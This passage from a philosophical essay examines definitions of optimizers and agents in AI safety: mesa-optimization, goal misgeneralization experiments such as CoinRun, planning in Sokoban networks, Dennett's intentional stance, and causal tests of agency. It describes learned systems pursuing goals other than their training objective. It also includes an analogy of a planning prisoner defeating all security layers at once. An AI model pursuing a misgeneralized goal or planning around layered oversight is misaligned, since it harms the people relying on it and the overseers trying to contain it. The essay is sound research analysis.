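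The criterion is a better complexity penalty than the one readers had proposed for the liver, since it sets a definite trade-off between simplicity and success and doesn't depend on the describer's education. It can also give results a defender doesn't want, which is a point in its favour. With Shin behind the player, most random policies do very well on "my side wins", because they play so badly that Shin takes over. That goal therefore scores close to zero even before subtracting its length. "Win with my own moves" scores higher because it fits the player's behaviour much better, though it is slightly longer.

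If the player wants to win unaided, this is the right answer. But the player may care only about the result and not know that Shin is there, in which case the criterion counts the player's ignorance as a preference for winning unaided.

The replier gave a starker example. Alice, a different Alice from Filan's, has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. Judged by what she brings about, she pursues the simple goal of destroying paintings with great success.

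We can avoid this by judging Alice's policy across all the worlds she might have been in, given her evidence. In most worlds where people supply such thorough proof that a button creates paintings, it probably does. But we have to decide how likely each of those worlds is. If we use the same probabilities for every agent, any agent whose expectations differ from ours will look foolish or perverse. If we use Alice's probabilities, we have to find out what she believes and what concepts she uses to think about the world, which the replier considered the central unsolved problem. We can't learn this from her button-pressing alone, since someone who hated paintings and knew what the button did would press it just as often.

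## Optimizers defined by internal search, and whether humans qualify

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed the kind of definition Filan wanted, one that refers to a system's internal workings. The paper counts a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score highly by an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions is a clear example.

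A bottle cap keeps water in but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer under this definition. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a thing has been optimized to do from what it optimizes for itself. The search requirement also excludes Flint's ball in a valley and the crab trap. The Go player in Filan's later example qualifies if a wish to win counts as an explicit objective, because the player compares moves whether or not Shin Jinseo is standing behind them.

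### The argument behind the definition

A training algorithm searches for numerical settings of a neural network that score well on a training objective, adjusting them step by step. Hubinger and colleagues asked what would follow if the resulting network also ran a search. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they took to mean "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training.

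Suppose a program learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so the program earns the same reward whether it learns to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it would navigate skilfully to the wrong things. Hubinger and colleagues found a precedent in evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children.

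They also gave reasons to expect training to produce search in the first place. In their toy model, training has P bits of optimization power to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a program that can do x bits of searching for itself, and training must spread whatever is left over all N situations. The optimization applied to each situation is then

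(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and training uses 300 of them to produce a program capable of 20 bits of search. With 10 kinds of situation, a program that doesn't search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each, and one that searches gets 700/10 + 20 = 90. With 100 kinds, the program that doesn't search gets 10 bits and the one that searches gets 27. Search becomes worthwhile as the environment gets more varied, because the program can devote all of its search to the situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

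In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition could not be based on behaviour. Two programs may behave identically throughout training, one by searching and the other by following rules of thumb, and then behave differently in a new environment. To ask which one training is likely to produce, we have to know how they differ internally. The definition was therefore needed for an argument that did not involve the bottle cap.

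Hubinger and colleagues' argument also relied on the assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Do humans have an explicit objective?

The first objections concerned systems that the definition leaves out. Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett pointed out in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that humans are supposed to be the prototype of a mesa-optimizer but don't seem to meet the definition. In Barnett's view, people usually consider three or four alternatives at most, after habit and rules of thumb have narrowed the options. There is also little reason to believe that the brain scores those few alternatives with an explicit function.

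Readers challenged both points. They objected that someone trying to get out of debt does search through options, at least some of the time, and asked why an objective isn't explicit if the brain encodes it in the connections between its neurons. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if one can extract it easily, and predicted that extracting a coherent objective from a human brain would be very hard. *AGI safety from first principles*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, raises the same difficulty by asking what a human brain explicitly represents, "if anything".

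Filan showed on AXRP that the word "explicit" is hard to apply even to a program whose code anyone can read. He imagined a maze-solving program with a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which the programmer has mistakenly set to a function that minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that its objective is the negative of the one its variable names suggest. That is surely right, but it means that we find an "explicit" objective by working out what the program does with a stored quantity, and with enough effort we might do the same for a brain.

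Hubinger considered humans mesa-optimizers "of a form" but not a central example. Searching before every muscle movement would take far too much computation, but people clearly plan some of the time, and they may use that planning to revise their habits. Counting humans on these grounds loosens the definition so that occasional search is enough.

One of Barnett's readers gave a good reason for loosening the definition. A prisoner might spend 23 hours a day reading, exercising and chatting, and one hour working on an escape. Psychologically, this prisoner resembles one who never plans to escape but would walk through an open door, but the resemblance would mislead the prison's architect. If five layers of security each independently stop 90 per cent of chance escapes, the prisoner without a plan gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts. The one who plans for an hour a day will look for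 a way to make all five fail together. Security therefore depends on whether search explains any substantial part of the behaviour. This criterion follows from the argument about risk, whatever we think the word "optimizer" ought to mean.

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to rescue. If humans fail it, the argument loses its only example of a selection process that produced a highly capable optimizer with aims of its own. If "explicit" is stretched to cover whatever is in a human brain, humans remain an example, but an explicit objective may then be unreadable. That would undermine part of the definition's appeal, the hope that researchers could look inside a network, find its objective and check it.

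### A network that follows a rule

Barnett's other counterexample was a program in a maze with keys and chests. It earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The program is a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output. It moves towards any key it detects and otherwise follows the wall. This works well when keys are scarce, but when keys are plentiful and chests are few, it keeps collecting keys it doesn't need.

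From the outside, the program seems to be maximizing its number of keys. According to Barnett, it makes a selection only at the last stage, when it takes the action its network scored highest. If "search" were stretched to cover that step, it would also cover image classifiers, which pick the highest-scoring label in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are not in general optimizers.

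Langosco, Koch and colleagues observed this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained feedforward networks in a version of this maze with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The networks routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers did not investigate whether the networks were searching internally, so the claim that a simple rule is enough rests on Barnett's description.

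The online discussion that followed included a similar example, a lunar lander trained with a landing pad that is always red. Its program checks whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below, and sets the thrusters to fixed strengths for each case. If the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it lands in the crater. A defender of the original definition replied that this program is still optimizing, with an objective that switches from case to case. This reply is monster-adjustment. A critic noted that, by the same reasoning, a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the outputs that its code produces.

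The defender's better reply was that such simple programs could never be capable enough to pose a serious risk. This reply addresses what the argument requires, without disputing the counterexample.

### Which steps need search?

To apply lemma-incorporation here, one has to separate the steps in which search does some work from those in which it doesn't.

| Step | Does it depend on internal search? |
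|---|---|
| Different goals can earn the same reward in training | No |
| Training in varied environments tends to produce programs that search | Yes, since this is a claim about search |
| The program remains competent in new environments | Search would explain this, but other procedures might too |
| Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can do more harm than plain failure | No |
| Researchers can find the objective inside the program and correct it | It depends on an explicit objective |

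The network that collects keys has the wrong goal even though it doesn't meet the definition's conditions, so it is not a counterexample to the conclusion that training can produce such a program. It is like the cube with a square tunnel, which satisfies Euler's formula but violates both of the Teacher's conditions. The picture frame required a stronger condition, but cases like these require a weaker one or a different proof.

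One of the paper's authors, replying to Barnett, accepted much of this. The author was happy to drop the claim that optimization describes agents well, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's goals generally differ from the standard training used to select it. Barnett had suggested falling back on "malign generalization", in which a trained system behaves so badly in use that we would rather it failed completely. The author thought this went too far because it no longer mentioned goals, and expected any solution to depend on a theory of how agents are built. Another participant also favoured the middle position, in which it makes sense to call a system goal-directed without assuming that it runs an internal search.

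A separate objection concerns the step about training producing search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a search procedure is a compact substitute for a complicated policy, and that training favours compact solutions. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a later essay, replies that search uses computing power and memory that could have gone into running a better policy, and that training does not favour compactness strongly enough to outweigh this. Its conclusion covers only search, so training may still produce goal-directed behaviour. If the essay is right, the second step in the table fails, but the first and fourth are unaffected.

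*AGI safety from first principles* replaces the single criterion with six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, concern for consequences, the scale of those consequences, coherence and flexibility. Some of these come directly from the argument that an AI system might seek power as a means to its ends. Scale is included, for example, because a system concerned only with small, local events would gain little from power. Humans qualify easily, though they are not perfectly coherent. The essay doesn't claim that the list is complete or precise, and it gives no rule for combining the traits, so counterexamples are hard to find.

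### Goal misgeneralization

Much of the argument came to rely on the concept of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say this occurs when a program keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. They state that this can happen without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Langosco and colleagues' main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. They trained networks for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, beside a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the networks generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Networks trained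 with randomly placed coins in just 2 per cent of levels went for the coin far more often.

Some coins lie in the program's path, so we need to know how many it would collect by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline program. The small difference may only reflect the trained program's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), their program scored almost the same as before. Together, these results make it hard to maintain that the program was looking for the coin.

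Another test bears on whether a network's objective can be read from the network. The networks had two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the end wall, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the critic's estimates had revealed the goal, the program should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This result doesn't contradict the search definition, because the critic only guides training and doesn't choose moves during play. But it shows that a score represented in a network can be a poor predictor of what the network will do.

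Shah and colleagues extended the concept of goal misgeneralization from reinforcement learning to learning systems of any kind. They call a system capable of a task if one can quickly tune it to perform the task well, and they call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour in a new setting is consistent only with some other goal. The system need not represent a goal or run a search internally.

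One example from Shah and colleagues is a program that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always chose a wrong order, the program followed it, collecting penalties it could observe, and did far worse than a program moving at random. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. The first failure is goal misgeneralization and the second is a loss of ability. This distinction preserves the fourth step of the argument, because only the program that kept its abilities did worse than random.

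### What the wider concept gives up

If the definition requires competent pursuit of a wrong goal instead of search, it covers Barnett's network. It also covers humans, with no need to settle whether their search is "explicit". The change also let researchers test the argument on existing programs. Hubinger and colleagues had offered no demonstration in 2019, partly because nobody could reliably tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer.

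The main loss is the explanation that search was supposed to give of why a program stays competent in new environments and why training might produce such a program. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their concept doesn't predict whether training will yield the intended goal or another one, only that either is possible. Many of their examples were also built to show the failure, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

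Researchers have also extended the concept to image classifiers. Shah and colleagues cite one trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It learned to label any picture with snow "wolf", which they interpret as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. The first step of the argument applies to the classifier, since "detect wolves" and "detect snow" fit the training pictures equally well, so this is partly theoretical stretching. The fourth step applies much less well, because a classifier that only attaches labels cannot use its abilities to bring about ever worse states of the world. Langosco and colleagues, who confine their definition to reinforcement learning, find it hard to separate abilities from goals in a classifier. In reinforcement learning, the two correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and understanding what earns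 reward.

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a follow-up to the 2019 paper, calls an agent "capability robust" if it still performs well outside training on its behavioural objective, the objective its behaviour appears to optimize. If we fit that objective to everything the agent does, no agent can fail the test. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a "non-trivial" task in their examples. The 2019 definition did not need such a clause because it was based on a procedure inside the system.

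### Search inside trained networks

Researchers have since begun to look for that procedure. Much of the clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. A careless push can leave a box stuck, so planning helps. The networks in these studies were trained with model-free reinforcement learning, which does not supply a planning procedure.

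*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a puzzle-solving recurrent network, which can process information over several steps. Earlier work had found that the network's success rate rose by 4.7 per cent when it received the first view of the puzzle ten times before moving, which gave it extra time to compute. The 2025 study found that many of the network's internal channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, and the results held for four others trained independently.

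*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether a network is only recalling routes it learned to associate with familiar layouts. It uses levels with no player on the board, which the network never saw in training. The network still formed plans that connected boxes to targets. The paper presents this as evidence of a learned search procedure. The result is evidence against memorized routes, but a fixed rule for extending paths from boxes towards targets might also operate without a player.

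Given these findings, the Sokoban networks come close to meeting the first half of the 2019 definition, but a stored route is not an objective for ranking routes. A strict reading of "explicitly represented" could therefore exclude both these networks and humans. A looser reading that counts objectives implicit in how a system plans would probably admit both.

On the looser reading, learned optimizers appeared earlier than Hubinger and colleagues expected. In 2019 they thought mesa-optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, but the type of network in the 2025 Sokoban study dates from 2019. The definition would also include this harmless puzzle-solver while excluding the key-collecting network that illustrates the danger.

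The same question now arises for language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tries to locate planning inside them by intervening on their internals, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links such planning to model size. If planning depends on size, a large model could meet the definition when a smaller one built and trained in the same way does not. Planning towards a later word would not meet the definition by itself, because a model can prepare for one continuation without comparing it with others.

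## Thermostats and programs: defining agency relative to an observer's description

The definitions so far base agency on a system's movements, its results or its internal workings. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead with the person trying to predict the system. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and acts on them sensibly. A thermostat might then be an agent under one description and not under another, and several later definitions explicitly make agency depend on the description.

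### The intentional stance and its counterexamples

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. People playing against a chess program usually take the intentional stance, because they can't follow millions of steps of computation but can look for the move a strong player would want to make.

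In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett raised an obvious counterexample to his own account. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would make it rational for the lectern not to move. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would stay put. The reply isn't ad hoc, because predictive power was already the reason for ascribing beliefs and desires.

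The reply does make agency depend on what else the observer knows. As Filan objected to a similar rule, someone who has a program's source code may be able to predict every step without mentioning a goal. Dennett answered this by imagining Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. A broker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and choices of words, all with the same effect on the market. Martians who never thought of these movements as orders to buy would miss what they have in common, a pattern that exists whether or not a particular observer needs it.

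*AGI safety from first principles* points out a further limit of the intentional stance, which yields predictions only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know that a chess program's makers wanted it to win, but with an unfamiliar neural network we are still trying to find out what the likely goals are.

Other philosophers looked for systems that we could predict perfectly from the intentional stance but that have no beliefs. In 1983 Christopher Peacocke described a human-looking puppet that a computer on Mars controls by radio, so that it behaves just as a person would. One can reply that the believer is the whole system, computer included, just as an ordinary puppet's cunning belongs to the puppeteer. This reply redraws the boundary of the system, and it helps only if the computer is a plausible believer.

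In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and answers each remark by looking up a suitable continuation. Block thought such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any wit in its answers would belong to the people who wrote the entries. He was arguing against the idea that behaviour alone can show intelligence, but the example applies equally to beliefs.

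The usual reply, which Dennett also made, is that the table would be impossibly large. If there were 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would have to hold 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that can really converse must therefore work some other way. Block accepted that nobody could build the machine, but he was asking what intelligence is, and for that he thought it was enough that the machine was logically possible.

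The reply is a form of exception-barring, because it restricts the claim to systems that could exist. That is reasonable if we want the intentional stance to guide predictions. But, like Adlam and colleagues' argument against lookup tables, it doesn't cover simple cases. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a table of best moves would fit in a book. We can predict the table's moves very well by assuming that it wants to avoid losing. A defender of the intentional stance must either accept the table as a very limited agent or exclude it because of how it works inside.

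### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less rationally. Each hypothesis combines many possible rules or goals. If we start by considering both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

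Suppose a beetle comes to ten forks in a row. Food lies at random on the left or right of each, and the beetle takes the side with the food nine times. If the beetle is an agent that wants food and chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, the probability of this exact series of turns is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If it is a device that turns at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the beetle is an agent is now about 97.5 per cent.

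If the random device is replaced with one that turns towards the smell of food and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the new device predicts the beetle's turns exactly as well as the agent does. The probability of agency then falls to 50 per cent, even though the beetle's behaviour hasn't changed. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat at about this point, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

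A falling stone is easier to classify as a non-agent, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. It plays well even without look-ahead search, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its parameters. By this standard the network could count as an agent, even though it would fail a definition that requires internal search.

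Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices react to what is in front of them and to their own last move, while each possible agent has one of the balloons as its goal. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
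|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the magenta balloon the difference is 6.85, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The random walk is classified as a device with a probability of 92 per cent, although neither explanation is good, because the comparison measures only which of the two is better.

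The result also depends on which goals are allowed. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.14, worse than the 64.49 for describing it as a device, so the odds are about a trillion to one against agency. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description's score improved to 30.30 and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour.

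This is a repair, but it has independent support. Orseau and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often switched goals partway along a path. The calculation also penalizes switching, since an agent that can switch has to spread its probability over more possible paths. The classification of the wall-follower as a device is less secure, because the test allowed only balloons as goals, and a goal that concerned walls might have made the agent description fit better.

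The theoretical version of the definition allows every computable rule and goal, and halves the weight of each for every extra bit needed to describe it. This creates a new difficulty, because a device's program can contain a general planner that needs only to be given a goal. If the planner takes c bits to write, describing an agent as a device adds at most c bits, so the odds in favour of agency can never be much more than 2ᶜ to 1, however purposeful the behaviour looks.

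Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, so that a planner can't easily be passed off as a device. But this may penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they also suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. The only reason they give for doubling it is to offset this unwanted result, which makes it an ad hoc repair, unlike goal-switching.

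### Would the thermostat act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this kind of comparison considers only what a system does. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, so it might count as an agent. The example is weaker than it looks, because the rock can already be described very briefly as a device that stays where it is. But the objection leads to a different test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. The rock fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

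Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chances of reaching the cheese are

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will go left. The same happens if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

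The test gives the verdicts Filan wanted on two of his cases, without a penalty for complicated goals. A liver would work the same way if its owner's salary no longer depended on good health, so income isn't its goal. The Go player would choose different moves if told that the side with less territory wins, whether or not Shin Jinseo is waiting to take over.

Suppose someone replaces the heater that a thermostat controls with a cooler. When the room falls to 18 degrees with the dial set to 20, the thermostat switches the cooler on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. A person who wanted a warm room would soon turn it off. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a thermostat that switched the cooler on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with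 the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

By the same reasoning, a bottle cap is part of an agent, because its manufacturer would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks. This conclusion may be harmless, since the system that combines the cap and its manufacturer includes people, who are agents anyway. But describing the larger system as an agent then tells us little about the cap or the thermostat.

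Whether to include the process that created a system matters more for trained programs. A program's policy is usually fixed after training, so Kenton and colleagues say that the agent is generally the program together with its training process, not the program alone. The CoinRun networks that ran skilfully past the coin would therefore not be agents during the test in which they showed the wrong goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that including the creation process may be inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever produced them.

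Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their definition on this one but treat agency as a matter of degree. They exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt, and count a language model as adapting because it adjusts its answers to the conversation. But the model's weights don't change during the conversation, so one could equally say that it follows a fixed policy whose input is the whole conversation. Whether the model adapts depends on what we call the policy and the input.

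Whether a thermostat appears to adapt depends on what the observer records. If a heater loses half its power, the thermostat leaves it on for longer. Someone who records the hours of heating each day will see a response, while someone who records only the rule "on below 20 degrees" will see no change. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail in a description can affect whether their method finds an agent. They also note that leaving out a variable changes how the method labels the others. In their mouse example, without a variable for the cheese, the mouse's position would appear to be its goal.

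Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that only decisions respond to changes in the way the procedure detects. The proof that the procedure produces no false positives relies on this assumption, so the proof can't show that only agents respond in that way. The theorem makes the definition usable, but it remains open whether the definition matches what people mean by "agent".

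### Measuring goal-directedness

In the mouse example, Kenton and colleagues model the mouse's decision rule and the behaviour of the ice as special variables called mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that there is no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

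Their own measure, which does not need mechanisms, is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. It uses whichever level of competence gives the best predictions, so it does not assume that every agent is perfect.

Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction comes from an agent that wants cheese and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which gives

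goal-directedness = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score does not depend on the units used to measure the goal, and that it is 0 for goals the system cannot affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. In a simple model where the room is either too cold or too warm, a working thermostat always makes the better choice and gets the maximum score. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat always makes the worse choice but still gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving harmful choices a negative score, which would separate the two cases. Even then, the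 working thermostat would be as goal-directed as possible by this measure but not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test.

The score also depends on which outcomes we measure. If we allow goals about a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

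In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a program moves through a 4-by-10 grid towards a goal region one to four squares long. As the region grew from one square to three, the optimal program's score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the program is aiming at it. When they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The programs went to the nearest squares of the region, so the best-fitting goal was to reach just those squares.

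This supports a complaint by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Replacing the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand could help distinguish these goals, but each experiment settles only the difference it tests, and there is always a finer difference left to test.

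Their other counterexamples are less convincing. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition is too permissive because random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour in these cases. But if every choice leads to an equally good result, the goal can't help us predict the choice, and the score is zero. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese. That is true, but a measure that gives every mouse in that grid a score of zero is not too permissive.

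Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The tennis example supports a narrower conclusion, that the score is objective once we have specified the goal and the variables, but that the measure gives us no way to choose them.

### Is all agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version of this view. It starts from an existing account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that deciding whether a system meets each of these conditions requires a further choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

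- **Boundary:** A stick can be part of the person who wields it or part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables someone put into it, as Kenton and colleagues had noted.
- **Goals:** We can credit any system with some goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Adaptation:** A program that always responds in the same way to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

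The argument about goals has the firmest basis. Research on inferring goals from behaviour has shown that any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally. Behaviour alone therefore never determines the goal, so we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They conclude that any measurement of agency requires a frame, but their supporting claims are weaker. They say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that in some cases two plausible sets of variables lead to different conclusions about the source of action. A measurement can require a frame even where every plausible frame gives the same answer, as is presumably true for a person choosing lunch, so frame-dependence makes a practical difference only where plausible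 frames disagree.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from agency being relative to a frame either. Motion is also relative to a frame. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground. This isn't a matter of opinion, because a rule converts one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system, which would bring back Dennett's criterion.

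The most direct reply comes from Kagan and colleagues, who object in a footnote that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This is a drawback of the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Their hierarchy, in which only Class III systems change their own rules, is also open to the argument about adaptation. If a thermostat learns when a household gets up, we can say that its rule changes each week, which puts it in Class III, or that it has one fixed rule whose input includes all the previous weeks, which puts it in Class II.

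Other recent work looks for the right description in the system itself. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the worry that verdicts based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes, and looks instead for laws that belong to the agent. *A Matter of Time* starts from how living things maintain themselves. Its formal models, including statistical boundaries between a system and its surroundings, only redescribe an organisation already identified on other grounds. Starting from self-maintenance gives a reason to draw the boundary around a whole organism rather than half of one. But it settles the thermostat's case by making life the starting point, which someone who counts machines as agents has no reason to accept.

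*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative to an observer's description, but requires the observer to state, before calling a system an agent, what counts as outside it, which of its features count as objects, how far ahead to look and what keeps it going. Two systems can be compared only under the same choices. This wouldn't tell us which choices to make, but it would stop someone from describing a favoured system generously and its rivals strictly.

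### When one system has two descriptions

Lakatos's Rho counted the urchin's faces as triangles instead of stars. Both counts were accurate, but Rho was wrong to choose between them by whether they made Euler's formula true. The thermostat also has two accurate descriptions. It is not an agent by itself, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, but it is part of one if we include its designers. Someone who states which description they are using makes a claim that can be shown to be false. For example, if a thermostat reversed its rule after someone installed a cooler, that would refute the claim that it doesn't adapt.

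In some cases, relativity does look like a discovery. In an actor-critic system, a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will earn. The actor pursues a high prediction and the critic pursues an accurate one, so neither is trying to maximise the actual reward. Yet the system as a whole does seem to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed diagram with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent. Insisting that only one is right would lose something, since the detailed diagram shows how the parts work and the coarser one shows what they achieve together.

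They also identify a third diagram, which is wrong. It treats the critic as the only agent and implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward. So a system can have two good descriptions without every description being acceptable.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats the coarser diagram as legitimate only if it is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. Roughly, this means that it must give the right results both when someone intervenes in the system and when nobody does. Matthiessen and Jonquières had no comparable check when they drew different hidden edges on the crested cube, because each needed only a total of 2.

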